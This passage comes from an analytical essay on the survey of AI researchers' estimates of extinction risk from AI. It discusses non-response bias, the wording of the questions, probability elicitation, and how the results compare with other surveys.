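Grace concedes that people who work on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in it. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance and were excluded, about 53 percent of the remaining respondents would still have given such outcomes at least that chance.

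These arguments deal well with the suspicion that committed activists produced the result, but less well with a mild bias in who responded, of the kind in the formula. Among people who had never thought much about AI risk, those who felt vaguely uneasy about the future may still have been slightly more willing to open an email about it than those who find the subject silly. A group's median can be 5 percent among respondents and lower among non-respondents, whether or not its members had thought about the question before.

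Yet the tilt is harder to explain in this group than in any other. Many of these people probably formed their opinion while reading the question, in which case it cannot have affected their decision to reply. Christiano thought this lack of prior thought complicated the interpretation of the survey much more than non-response did. In his view, typical machine-learning researchers have not thought seriously about the impacts of AI, but intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible.

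The comparison uses the medians for the extinction questions. It does not use the appendix percentages on how much respondents had already thought about the subject that conflict with the neighbouring table. The team has posted its anonymised data, so other researchers can work out which of those two tables is wrong.

A better test would be to persuade some of the people who normally don't respond to take the survey, and see whether their answers differ. lilly suggested inviting 4,000 researchers at random and offering them more, perhaps $100 each. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample could be a good way to measure non-response bias. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. In the FAQ, Grace nevertheless lists non-response bias among the survey's real limitations and says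 the team could estimate it by paying some respondents much more than $50.

The 2023 pilot nearly tested whether reluctant researchers are less worried about AI than willing ones. The team offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and the payment brought in people who would not have replied without it. But the team then offered the money to the unpaid group as well, which ended the experiment.

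## The wording of the questions about extinction

Several critics think the survey's questions pushed respondents toward alarming answers, a problem that a representative sample would do little to fix. The disputed numbers come from four questions, which differ enough that an objection that holds for one may not hold for the others.

### What the team asked

In the question about long-run impact, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist and divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes. Only the two extremes included examples: "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three were "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

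The three extinction questions have almost the same wording. Respondents gave the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the broad version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control version. The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the broad one.

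The median was 10 percent for the control version and 5 percent for the other three questions. The means were further apart: 9 percent for the question about extremely bad long-run impact, 14.4 percent for the 100-year version, 16.2 percent for the broad version and 19.4 percent for the control version.

The journal article is inconsistent about whether the shares it reports for the extinction questions include people who answered exactly 10 percent. In the text, Grace and colleagues describe the shares as people who gave more than 10 percent, but they label a chart of the same results "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median for the control version is exactly 10 percent, and it would be higher if 51 percent of respondents had given more than 10 percent.

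### Do the questions presuppose danger?

Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argued that this framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He liked some of the questions but thought the survey focused on how much people should worry.

Mathias Sundin had made a similar complaint on Upcarta about the 2022 edition. He wrote that the extinction questions deal only with danger, while the long-run impact question also covers benefits, and its results look more hopeful. Of the 559 people who answered that question in 2022, 110 put the chance of extremely good outcomes at 50 percent or more, and 50 put the chance of extremely bad outcomes that high.

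Two other parts of the questionnaire support Dietterich's criticism better than the extinction questions. In one, the team summarised an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In the other, it summarised a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether this pointed at an important problem. Neither part included a counterargument. The extinction questions came at the end of the survey, so some people may still have had Russell's warning in mind when they answered them.

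Another question is worded in the opposite direction, making it easy to dismiss concerns about future risks from AI. The team asked 671 people how far such concerns are due to "misunderstandings of AI research", and 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question about long-run impact is also balanced, with two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one, and respondents could give any of them zero probability. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, so seeing the word "extinction" did not stop them from rejecting the idea.

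Grace replied in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the topic deserves at least one survey. This is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it does not address the worry that the wording of the questions raises the estimates.

The results hint that the question format may have affected the answers. The mean probability was 9 percent when respondents had to weigh extremely bad outcomes against good ones, but 16.2 percent for the broad version of the extinction question, which doesn't mention good outcomes. The two questions also differ in what they assume and which outcomes they count, so the format may not explain the whole gap. In 2022 the gap was less than 2 percentage points, although only 149 people answered the broad version that year.

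### What the team checked

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace calls the finding of at least a 5 percent chance "robust across question variants", since all four questions have a median of 5 or 10 percent. She also argues that if researchers give at least 5 percent to a catastrophe within 100 years, or to one from loss of control, they should give at least as much to the broader question of a catastrophe from AI at any time, which includes those cases.

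The inference is sound for people whose probabilities are consistent with each other. The agreement is also evidence that the 5 percent median does not depend on one phrase, such as the time limit. The means agree much less closely. The highest (19.4 percent) is more than twice the lowest (9 percent). "Robust" therefore fairly describes the claim that the median is at least 5 percent, but not any more exact figure.

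Grace also writes that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. These 1,345 people rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Some critics had imagined that respondents met one question about extinction after another.

The word "everyday" does not fit every item on the list, which also included dangerous groups using AI to engineer viruses, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions. Reading the list could as easily have made respondents more worried about extinction as less worried.

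The team also ran one proper experiment on wording, in which half the respondents to the question on AI safety research saw an extra example about bias. Across 1,329 answers, the two halves' answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The p-value was .564, meaning that if the extra example had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

However, both halves saw "research on long-term existential risks from AI systems" among the examples. The result suggests that adding a present-day harm makes little difference when existential risk is already on the list. It does not show what would happen if the team took existential risk off the list, and it concerns research priorities, not probabilities.

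The comparison of the four main questions has the same limit. All four mention extinction, so the agreement between their answers cannot show that mentioning it has no effect. If the word raised everyone's answers by the same amount, the answers to the four questions would agree just as closely.

### How to test the effect of mentioning extinction

The long-run impact question would be the best one to test, because "extremely bad" makes sense without an example. The team could show half of the respondents the current wording and the other half "extremely bad" by itself. With about 1,350 people in each half, the team would have a good chance of detecting a shift of 5 or 6 points in the share who give that outcome a probability of at least 5 percent.

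The result would need careful interpretation, because the example also indicates how bad "extremely bad" is meant to be. Without it, some respondents might count milder disasters and give higher probabilities, which could hide a drop caused by not mentioning extinction. A third group could see a different example of similar severity, such as permanent worldwide tyranny.

This would not work for the extinction questions, which make no sense without the word. The team could instead ask half of the respondents for the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, and the other half for the chance that humanity avoids both. If the wording has no effect, the two means should add up to about 100 percent.

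The existing data allow a more limited test. Some respondents were randomly chosen to rate the eleven scenarios before they reached the long-run impact question, and their ratings identify them. If the file that Grace and colleagues posted keeps each person's answers together, anyone can compare the probabilities that this group and the other respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes. The difference between the two groups' shares would have a margin of error of just under 4 percentage points. The journal article does not include this comparison.

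It would show whether thinking about other AI risks first changes the answers. But everyone had already read about extinction in the long-run impact question, so it could not show how people answer the extinction questions without having read about it.

### Assuming that HLMI will exist

Dietterich also objected that some of the questions require respondents to assume that someone will build HLMI, which not every AI researcher expects. He said that almost any answer to such a question could support alarming conclusions.

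He is right that the long-run impact question makes this assumption. Respondents could not skip it, so a researcher who considered HLMI impossible had to accept the premise or leave the survey. Such researchers could express their doubts in the questions about dates by answering "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

But the objection does not apply to the three extinction questions, because none of them mentions HLMI. The phrase "future AI advances" presupposes only that AI will keep improving. The control version refers to "future advanced AI systems" without specifying how advanced they are.

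The answer to the long-run impact question is a conditional probability, which means that it holds only if the assumption comes true. To get the overall probability of an extremely bad outcome, one also has to consider how likely HLMI is and what could happen without it:

P(bad) = P(HLMI) × P(bad if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(bad if no HLMI)

Suppose two researchers both give extremely bad outcomes a 5 percent chance if HLMI is ever built and a 1 percent chance if it is not, because less capable systems could still help someone make a deadly virus. Both would enter 5 percent in the survey. If one of them thinks there is a 60 percent chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, her overall probability of extremely bad outcomes is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 percent. If the other thinks there is only a 10 percent chance, his is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 percent.

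Treating the 5 percent as the overall chance of disaster would therefore overstate how worried these two are, especially the second. Correcting for this requires each person's own estimate for HLMI, not just the published medians. The correction is probably modest for most respondents, because the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 and the long-run impact question has no deadline.

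The extinction questions are a better reply to Dietterich. If assuming HLMI had inflated the results, dropping the assumption should have lowered them, but the mean was higher for all three extinction questions, which did not assume it. Some respondents may still have had HLMI in mind from earlier in the survey, but they could allow for the possibility that it never arrives, and the median was still 5 percent or more.

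### No mechanism and no date

Tim van Erven told Scientific American that the survey emphasises "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. He added that the scenarios are unclear about what the AI could do and when. Sundin wrote on Upcarta that asking today's researchers about the existential risk from human-level AI is like asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet.

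Each detail that van Erven says is missing appears in one of the four questions. The control version gives a very general mechanism. The long-run impact question specifies a level of capability through its definition of HLMI. The 100-year version sets a time limit. But no question combines all three, so van Erven is right that nobody gave a probability for a well-specified scenario.

The missing date seems to matter least. When the question set a 100-year limit, the mean answer was 14.4 percent, compared with 16.2 percent without the limit, and the share of respondents giving at least 10 percent was 41 percent, compared with 47 percent. Taken at face value, these means imply that nearly nine tenths of the average risk falls within a century. This is only a rough estimate, because different people answered the two versions and the 1.8-point difference between the means has a margin of error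 of about 2 points.

Leaving out the mechanism lets a researcher who sees several ways for AI to cause a catastrophe count all of them in one estimate, whereas a question about a single way would measure only part of the risk. But two people who both answer 5 percent may have entirely different events in mind, and a policy that prevents one event might do nothing about the other.

Other parts of the survey give some idea of what respondents consider plausible. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. Only one got a median below "even chance", and it was "take actions to attain power", which is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger. But 73 percent of those who rated the eleven scenarios thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers may therefore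 worry more about people misusing AI than about AI seizing power. However, a rating of concern is not a probability, and we can't tell from either result what respondents were picturing when they typed "5". A random subset also got open-ended follow-up questions, and their answers might show this.

More detail might not produce better numbers, however. The team tried naming a mechanism in the control version, and the answers went up.

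### The narrower question that got higher answers

The broad version of the question covers any catastrophe that AI causes, and the control version covers only those that AI causes because humans cannot control it. The probability for the control version therefore cannot be higher. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10 percent for the control version and 5 percent for the broad one. Grace herself called the control result "weirdly more" than the other in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

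Melanie Mitchell pointed out this oddity in 2023 when she checked the claim about "half of AI researchers", which was based on the control version. Upcarta also complained that Tristan Harris and others had chosen the question with the higher result.

The medians make the difference look bigger than it is. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave the broad version a probability of at least 10 percent, and the share for the control version was only about 4 points higher. The broad version's median was 5 percent, so no more than about 3 percent of respondents can have answered between 5 and 10 percent. People prefer round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

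In 2022, AI Impacts offered two explanations, one of which was noise. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, and one group may by chance have included more worried researchers.

The noise explanation was reasonable at the time but is now much weaker. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues includes standard deviations, which measure the spread of the answers and can be used to calculate a margin of error for the difference between the means.

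| Edition | Broad version, mean | Control version, mean | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.7% | 20.5% | 4.8 points | ± 5.4 points |
| 2023 | 16.2% | 19.4% | 3.2 points | ± 2.3 points |

In 2022 the difference was within the margin of error. In 2023 it was smaller, but the samples were much larger, and chance alone would produce a difference of this size less than one time in a hundred. Both surveys found a difference in the same direction, so the wording probably raised the answers.

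The other explanation was the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture, even when that conflicts with the rules of probability. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the same way, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" may bring a familiar story to mind, while "future AI advances" is too abstract to do so.

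Another possible explanation is that some respondents took the control version to mean "if humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is it that this causes extinction?" Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent, and the chance of catastrophe in that case at 40 percent, should answer 12 percent to the question as written but 40 percent under this other reading. A few such misreadings would be enough to raise the mean by 3 points. Asking people to explain their answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

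Either way, the 10 percent figure is a poor summary of what researchers believe, and the broad version of the question is the better one to quote. The effect of the wording is too small to cast doubt on the claim that the median researcher puts the chance at 5 percent or more. But it shows that a few words can change the mean by about a fifth, even among people with a lot of quantitative training.

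The more specific scenarios van Erven requested could produce more alarming results if describing a vivid mechanism makes a catastrophe seem more likely. The team could guard against this by first asking respondents for a total probability and then asking them to divide it among several mechanisms, including "other".

### Extinction or disempowerment

Grace added two questions that explicitly mention extinction in 2022 because she thought the earlier wording had left unclear how bad an "extremely bad" outcome had to be. The median answers were 5 and 10 percent. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, she guessed from these medians that many of the "extremely bad" answers referred to disasters on the level of human extinction. Grace and colleagues suggest the same more cautiously in the journal article.

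Similar medians are weak evidence for this, because people can give the same number to different events. The new questions also introduced an ambiguity by combining extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". An answer of 5 percent can come from someone who is worried only about extinction, or from someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone but might permanently take over all important decisions from humans.

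The meaning of "disempowerment" is also unclear. "Permanent and severe" rules out a temporary loss of influence, but researchers would disagree about whether people would be disempowered in a future where machines run everything and people live long, comfortable lives with no say in how the world works. Some of those who thought so might not consider this future extremely bad, which could be one reason why the mean was higher for the extinction questions than for extremely bad outcomes.

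Grace concedes the main point in the AI Impacts FAQ, that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She made the questions broader because she is interested in any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. She writes that there is some evidence that the fraction for literal extinction is low, because some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues.

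With this concession, the results are less specific but still meaningful. The questions include extinction among other outcomes, so a respondent who answers 5 percent to the broad version gives extinction a probability between 0 and 5 percent. The median for extinction alone should therefore be at most 5 percent, and it could be far lower. Many headlines shortened the result to "a 5 percent chance of extinction", which presents the upper limit as the estimate.

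Grace argues that the distinction between extinction and disempowerment is unimportant for many purposes. That seems right for deciding whether the danger deserves serious study, since both outcomes would be terrible and irreversible. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do because, as she points out, the two words may bring different causes to mind. An engineered virus could kill everyone without any AI system gaining power, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines could leave people powerless without killing anyone. Laboratory controls would help against the virus but not against the transfer of power.

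The team could fix the problem by giving some respondents a version that mentions only extinction. If it gave this version to half of the 1,321 people who got the broad one, about 660 would still answer the old wording, enough to keep comparing it with earlier years. Letting each respondent split their own answer into extinction and disempowerment would be better still, because with separate groups the narrower event could again get the higher estimate, as it did for loss of control.

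## Whether 5 percent means 5 percent, and what other surveys found

Most people have little practice in telling a 5 percent risk from a 0.05 percent one. A researcher who thinks extinction from AI is unlikely but can't rule it out has to express that as a number between 0 and 100, and she may write "5" to mean "small, but I don't know". If many respondents did this, the survey's median is a poor measure of how likely they think a catastrophe is. On reflection, they might give a number thousands of times lower.

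One experiment supports this worry, but its participants were members of the public, and nobody seems to have repeated it with AI researchers.

### The "1 in X" experiment

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. FRI published the results in a long report by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) and summarised it in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

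The report also covers a survey of 912 college graduates. When the team asked them for percentages, their median was 5 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the team first showed people ten examples of how likely other events are, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a person at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage.

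| Event before 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the answers fell by nearly six of them.

The second set of answers is weak evidence of what the graduates really believed. An answer of 1 in 30 million implies that AI is a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity this century than lightning is to kill a given person. That is hard to defend for anyone who knows that some experts disagree. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the people who say "10 percent" are right should still answer at least 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times higher.

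The examples may have pulled the answers down through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. One example was a 1 in 10 million event, and the medians were in the same region. But a scale from 0 to 100 is also an anchor, as a reader pointed out under the institute's announcement, and it pulls answers up.

The "1 in X" format can also mislead. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using it to compare risks, because readers may focus on the second number and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. A participant who made the same mistake could have entered a huge X for a danger she took seriously. The team changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

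The experiment does show that many educated people have no stable number in mind for risks like these. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the team was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the topics and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the estimates.

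AI researchers fall in between. They have far more mathematical training than the average graduate, but many respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) had hardly thought about the subject before, so the point about existing views doesn't apply to them.

### Grace's replies

Grace responds in the FAQ that this objection is unlikely to matter much. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 and would be unlikely to enter 5.

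On the long-run impact question, 42 percent of respondents entered a number below 5, so people who wanted to give a very low number had no trouble doing so. This is a good answer to the idea that respondents were rounding up tiny numbers. AI Impacts says in a footnote to the FAQ that many of the 0s and 1s may well stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this cannot affect the median and hardly affects the mean. Even if every answer below 5 had been a 4, replacing them all with 0 would lower the mean by only about 1.7 points.

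But a person with only a vague sense that a risk is low doesn't have a tiny number in mind to round. The college graduates are a counterexample to Grace's reasoning. They could have typed 0 or 1 percent for extinction from any cause, yet their median answer was 5 percent, and they later put the same risk at 1 in 15 million.

The survey's headline median of 5 percent also depends heavily on people who typed exactly 5. On the long-run impact question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent and 38 percent gave at least 10 percent. So about 20 percent gave at least 5 but less than 10, and nearly all of them probably wrote 5. If two in five of them meant something smaller, the median would fall below 5 percent.

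Grace's argument about the higher answers is stronger. If "5" means less than 1, she asks, does "10" mean less than 2, and what does "50" mean? It would be odd if many researchers believed in a risk above 10 percent and almost none believed in one of around 5 percent. Even if every 5 were really a 0, 38 percent of respondents would still have given at least 10 percent on the long-run impact question, and 47 percent on the broad version of the extinction question. A critic who wants to dismiss those answers too has to claim that the percentage format inflates the whole scale. That claim isn't absurd, because half of the college graduates had also given 5 percent or more for extinction from any cause, and their median still collapsed. But one experiment on laypeople is weak evidence that a machine-learning researcher who answers 30 percent believes the risk is one in a million.

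She also expects that, if people really held such tiny probabilities, those who think more about AI risk would tend to revise their numbers sharply downward, because they would have had time to compare it with other rare events. But respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median, 9 percent. This counts against the idea that 5 percent is just what people say before they have thought about the question. However, those respondents answered on the same percentage scale as everyone else, and they may never have compared AI risk with rare events such as lightning strikes.

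Finally, Grace notes that only one team has reported the effect, as far as she knows, and that even if it is real, answers in the "1 in X" format may be no more reliable than percentages. Both points are fair, but the second helps the survey less. If nobody can say which of two very different numbers is closer to a respondent's belief, both numbers are in doubt, including the percentage the survey reports.

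The median answer was 5 percent on three of the four questions. Grace cites this agreement between the question variants to defend the survey, but it fits the objection equally well, because we would expect the same result if 5 were a stock answer for risks that sound unlikely but serious.

### What a repeat on AI researchers would settle

Commenters under the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the format or the examples had lowered the answers more. One suggested a test in which some people would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning, and others would see common events in the "1 in X" format, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

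The ESPAI team could build this test into the broad version of the extinction question, which 1,321 people answered in 2023. A sample that size could be split into four groups of about 330, enough to test both formats with and without rare examples. Even a few dozen people per group would make a fall like the one among the graduates obvious, so most of the sample could keep the old wording.

If the median stayed near 1 in 20 in all four groups, the objection would fail for AI researchers. If it fell to one in several million, the 5 percent figure would no longer be usable as a measure of what AI researchers believe. A smaller drop seems more likely than either result. If the median were 1 in 200, the statement that half of AI researchers see a risk of at least 5 percent would depend on the format, but a 1 in 200 chance of permanent disempowerment would still be alarming by the standards people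 apply to aircraft or power stations.

The repeat alone would not show which number better reflects a respondent's views, so the team could also show each person her answer in both formats ("5 percent, or 1 in 20") and let her revise it. Some people might raise their estimates after seeing that they had rated AI less dangerous than lightning, while others might lower theirs after seeing "1 in 20". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving the same figure in several formats for a similar reason.

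*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's post about the tournament's future, lists better ways to elicit low probabilities among five topics for further research.

### Five studies with other questions or other people

Five other studies provide another check on the 5 percent figure. Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 ESPAI, led a 2019 survey of researchers at two of the same conferences. Its results on ethics and policy appear in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, and its forecasts appear in a companion paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, were asked whether they agreed with a series of statements. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London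 (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in 2024. Severin Field (2025) emailed AI professionals, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, to find out why experts disagree about existential risk. The fifth study is FRI's tournament.

| Study | Answers | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 | 17% | Chance that human-level AI turns out extremely bad | Median 2% |
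| NLP Community Metasurvey | 327 | 5% | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agree |
| FRI tournament | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | Recruited individually | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Medians 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | About 3% name existential risk |
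| Field | 111 | 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agree |

Only Zhang's survey and the tournament asked for a probability, and both got lower numbers than ESPAI.

Zhang's survey is the closest match. The team contacted 3,030 people, but the 20 percent response rate that Grace and colleagues cite is based on a smaller count of 2,652. The median answer was 2 percent, so at least half of the respondents gave 2 percent or less, compared with at most 42 percent on the long-run impact question in the 2023 ESPAI. If all 524 of Zhang's respondents answered the question, this gap of 8 points or more is too large to attribute to chance, since the margin of error is about 5 points.

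The year can't easily explain the gap either. ESPAI's median was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, so opinion would have had to dip in 2019 and then recover. The definition of human-level AI may have mattered more. Zhang's team asked about machines that can do "every or almost every" task that humans can do now, while ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A less powerful machine should cause fewer disasters. Whatever the reason, a similar team asked similar researchers and got a figure less than half as large, which is a good reason not to quote "5 percent" as if it were a precise measurement.

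### Experts and superforecasters

In the tournament, the AI experts' median of 3 percent is roughly in line with ESPAI. A somewhat lower answer is to be expected, because the tournament question covered only extinction, while ESPAI's extinction questions also count similarly severe disempowerment. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, about an eighth of the experts' median, is a real disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that both groups' forecasts changed little after four months of discussion in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

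Neither group is a neutral panel. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51 percent against 19 percent). One commenter on the announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, which might also make them more likely to believe in the risk. ESPAI took most people about 15 minutes, so this kind of selection should affect it much less.

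People who trust track records may prefer the superforecasters' number, but that record comes from questions that resolve within about two years. The institute also found that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is mild evidence for the lower numbers, though nobody knows whether that skill helps with predicting events decades away.

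The superforecasters' recent record on AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Someone can underestimate the pace of progress and still be right that the outcome will be safe. But if the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate rested partly on a belief that powerful AI was far off, that part of their reasoning now looks weaker.

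The college graduates' estimates were close to the experts'. The graduates gave 2 percent for extinction from AI, compared with the AI experts' 3 percent, and 5 percent for extinction from any cause, compared with 6 percent from the tournament's experts. Knowing the subject well seems to have made little difference to the estimates, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the experts' numbers reflect their expertise.

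### Agreeing with a statement

The NLP survey and Field's survey asked people whether they agreed with a statement. Improve the News' *Survey* reported the NLP result under a headline saying that 36 percent of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe. The NLP statement said only that AI decisions could plausibly cause such a catastrophe, and a person can find something plausible without fearing it. One researcher might call a 1 percent risk plausible, while another might keep the word for risks above 20 percent.

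The 36 percent is close to the 38 percent of ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, but this is probably a coincidence. Calling an outcome "plausible" doesn't mean giving it a 10 percent chance, and a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity. The result does support the weaker claim that serious concern extends well beyond a small fringe, because it comes from a different set of researchers, although the response rate was only a third of ESPAI's.

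The 78 percent in Field's survey agreed to an even weaker claim, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can believe that because they think concern will keep those risks small. His sample also deliberately included AI safety researchers. His more useful finding is that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. This is one of the main arguments for extinction-level risk. If ESPAI's respondents are similar, most of them gave their estimates without having heard of it.

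### Why 3 percent and half can both be true

The UCL survey looks like the sharpest contradiction of ESPAI. It ran in summer 2024, and the team published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. In a later article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answers "our survey suggests not".

Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that when the team asked researchers the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3 percent named existential risk. The headline misinterprets this result, because the question asked only for their greatest worry and gave the other 97 percent no room to mention a second.

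A researcher might be nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with false information and also put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent. Asked for her main worry, she may well name misinformation, because it is already doing visible damage. She would then be among the 97 percent in the UCL survey whose main worry is not extinction, yet she would be more worried about extinction than the median ESPAI respondent. If everyone thought as she does, nobody in the UCL survey would name extinction as their main worry, the ESPAI median would be 10 percent, and both results would be correct.

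Conversely, a researcher who puts extinction at 0.5 percent might name it as the greatest worry because so much would be lost. What people worry about most depends on how likely an event is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether it has been in the news. Inferring a probability from a ranking would require knowing how each person weighs these factors.

The results of the two surveys largely agree where they can be compared. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of the UCL respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent thought the two were roughly equal and 9 percent saw more risks. In ESPAI, 68 percent thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. From a list of concerns, 77 percent of the UCL respondents chose misinformation, 65 percent the use of personal data without consent and 59 percent cybercrime. More than half of the ESPAI respondents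 who rated misinformation also thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most respondents in both surveys were therefore optimistic about AI, and many worried about its everyday harms, but neither view rules out a 5 percent chance of disaster.

The UCL team concludes more broadly that researchers and policymakers should work on the risks that already concern the public and speculate less about future ones. The 3 percent figure partly supports this, because it suggests that most researchers would not put extinction at the top of the agenda, which the ESPAI medians can't show. However, it doesn't suggest that those researchers consider the risk negligible.

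### Grace's criticism of the UCL survey

In the FAQ, Grace criticises the UCL survey's methods. The survey was 53 percent larger than the 2023 ESPAI, but its response rate was 4 percent, compared with the ESPAI's 15 percent. She writes that O'Donovan and colleagues chose whom to contact in a way that outsiders can't check, do not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly.

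The complaint about the sample is the strongest. Anyone can look up who published at ESPAI's six venues, and a survey that reaches about 100,000 people (4,260 divided by 4 percent) needs an equally clear rule for who counts as an AI researcher. Depending on the reasons, excluding a fifth of the answers may be harmless or even necessary, for example if those people turned out not to work on AI.

The UCL survey's 4 percent response rate is a less convincing objection when it comes from Grace, because her defence of ESPAI's 15 percent applies to it too. But the UCL team has less evidence than she has on how the people who didn't reply differ from those who did.

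Non-response also has too small an effect to explain the difference between the two surveys. If the researchers who worry most about extinction were only a third as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be between 8 and 9 percent, by the selection formula from the discussion of ESPAI's response rate. That is still far below half. How the team sorted the written answers could matter as much. One reader might put an answer such as "losing control" or "autonomous weapons" under existential risk, while another might put it under a different heading.

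Asking the same people both questions would settle the matter most cleanly. The ESPAI team could add the UCL question to its next edition and report the probabilities given by those who name misinformation, job losses or anything else as their main worry.

### The 2024 edition and the surveys of 2026

For a while, it was hard to find a recent survey to compare with the 2023 one. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked forum readers for a survey from 2024 or 2025 that had found a similar risk (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Grace replied that her team's 2024 results "should be out soon", and she was still promising them in October.

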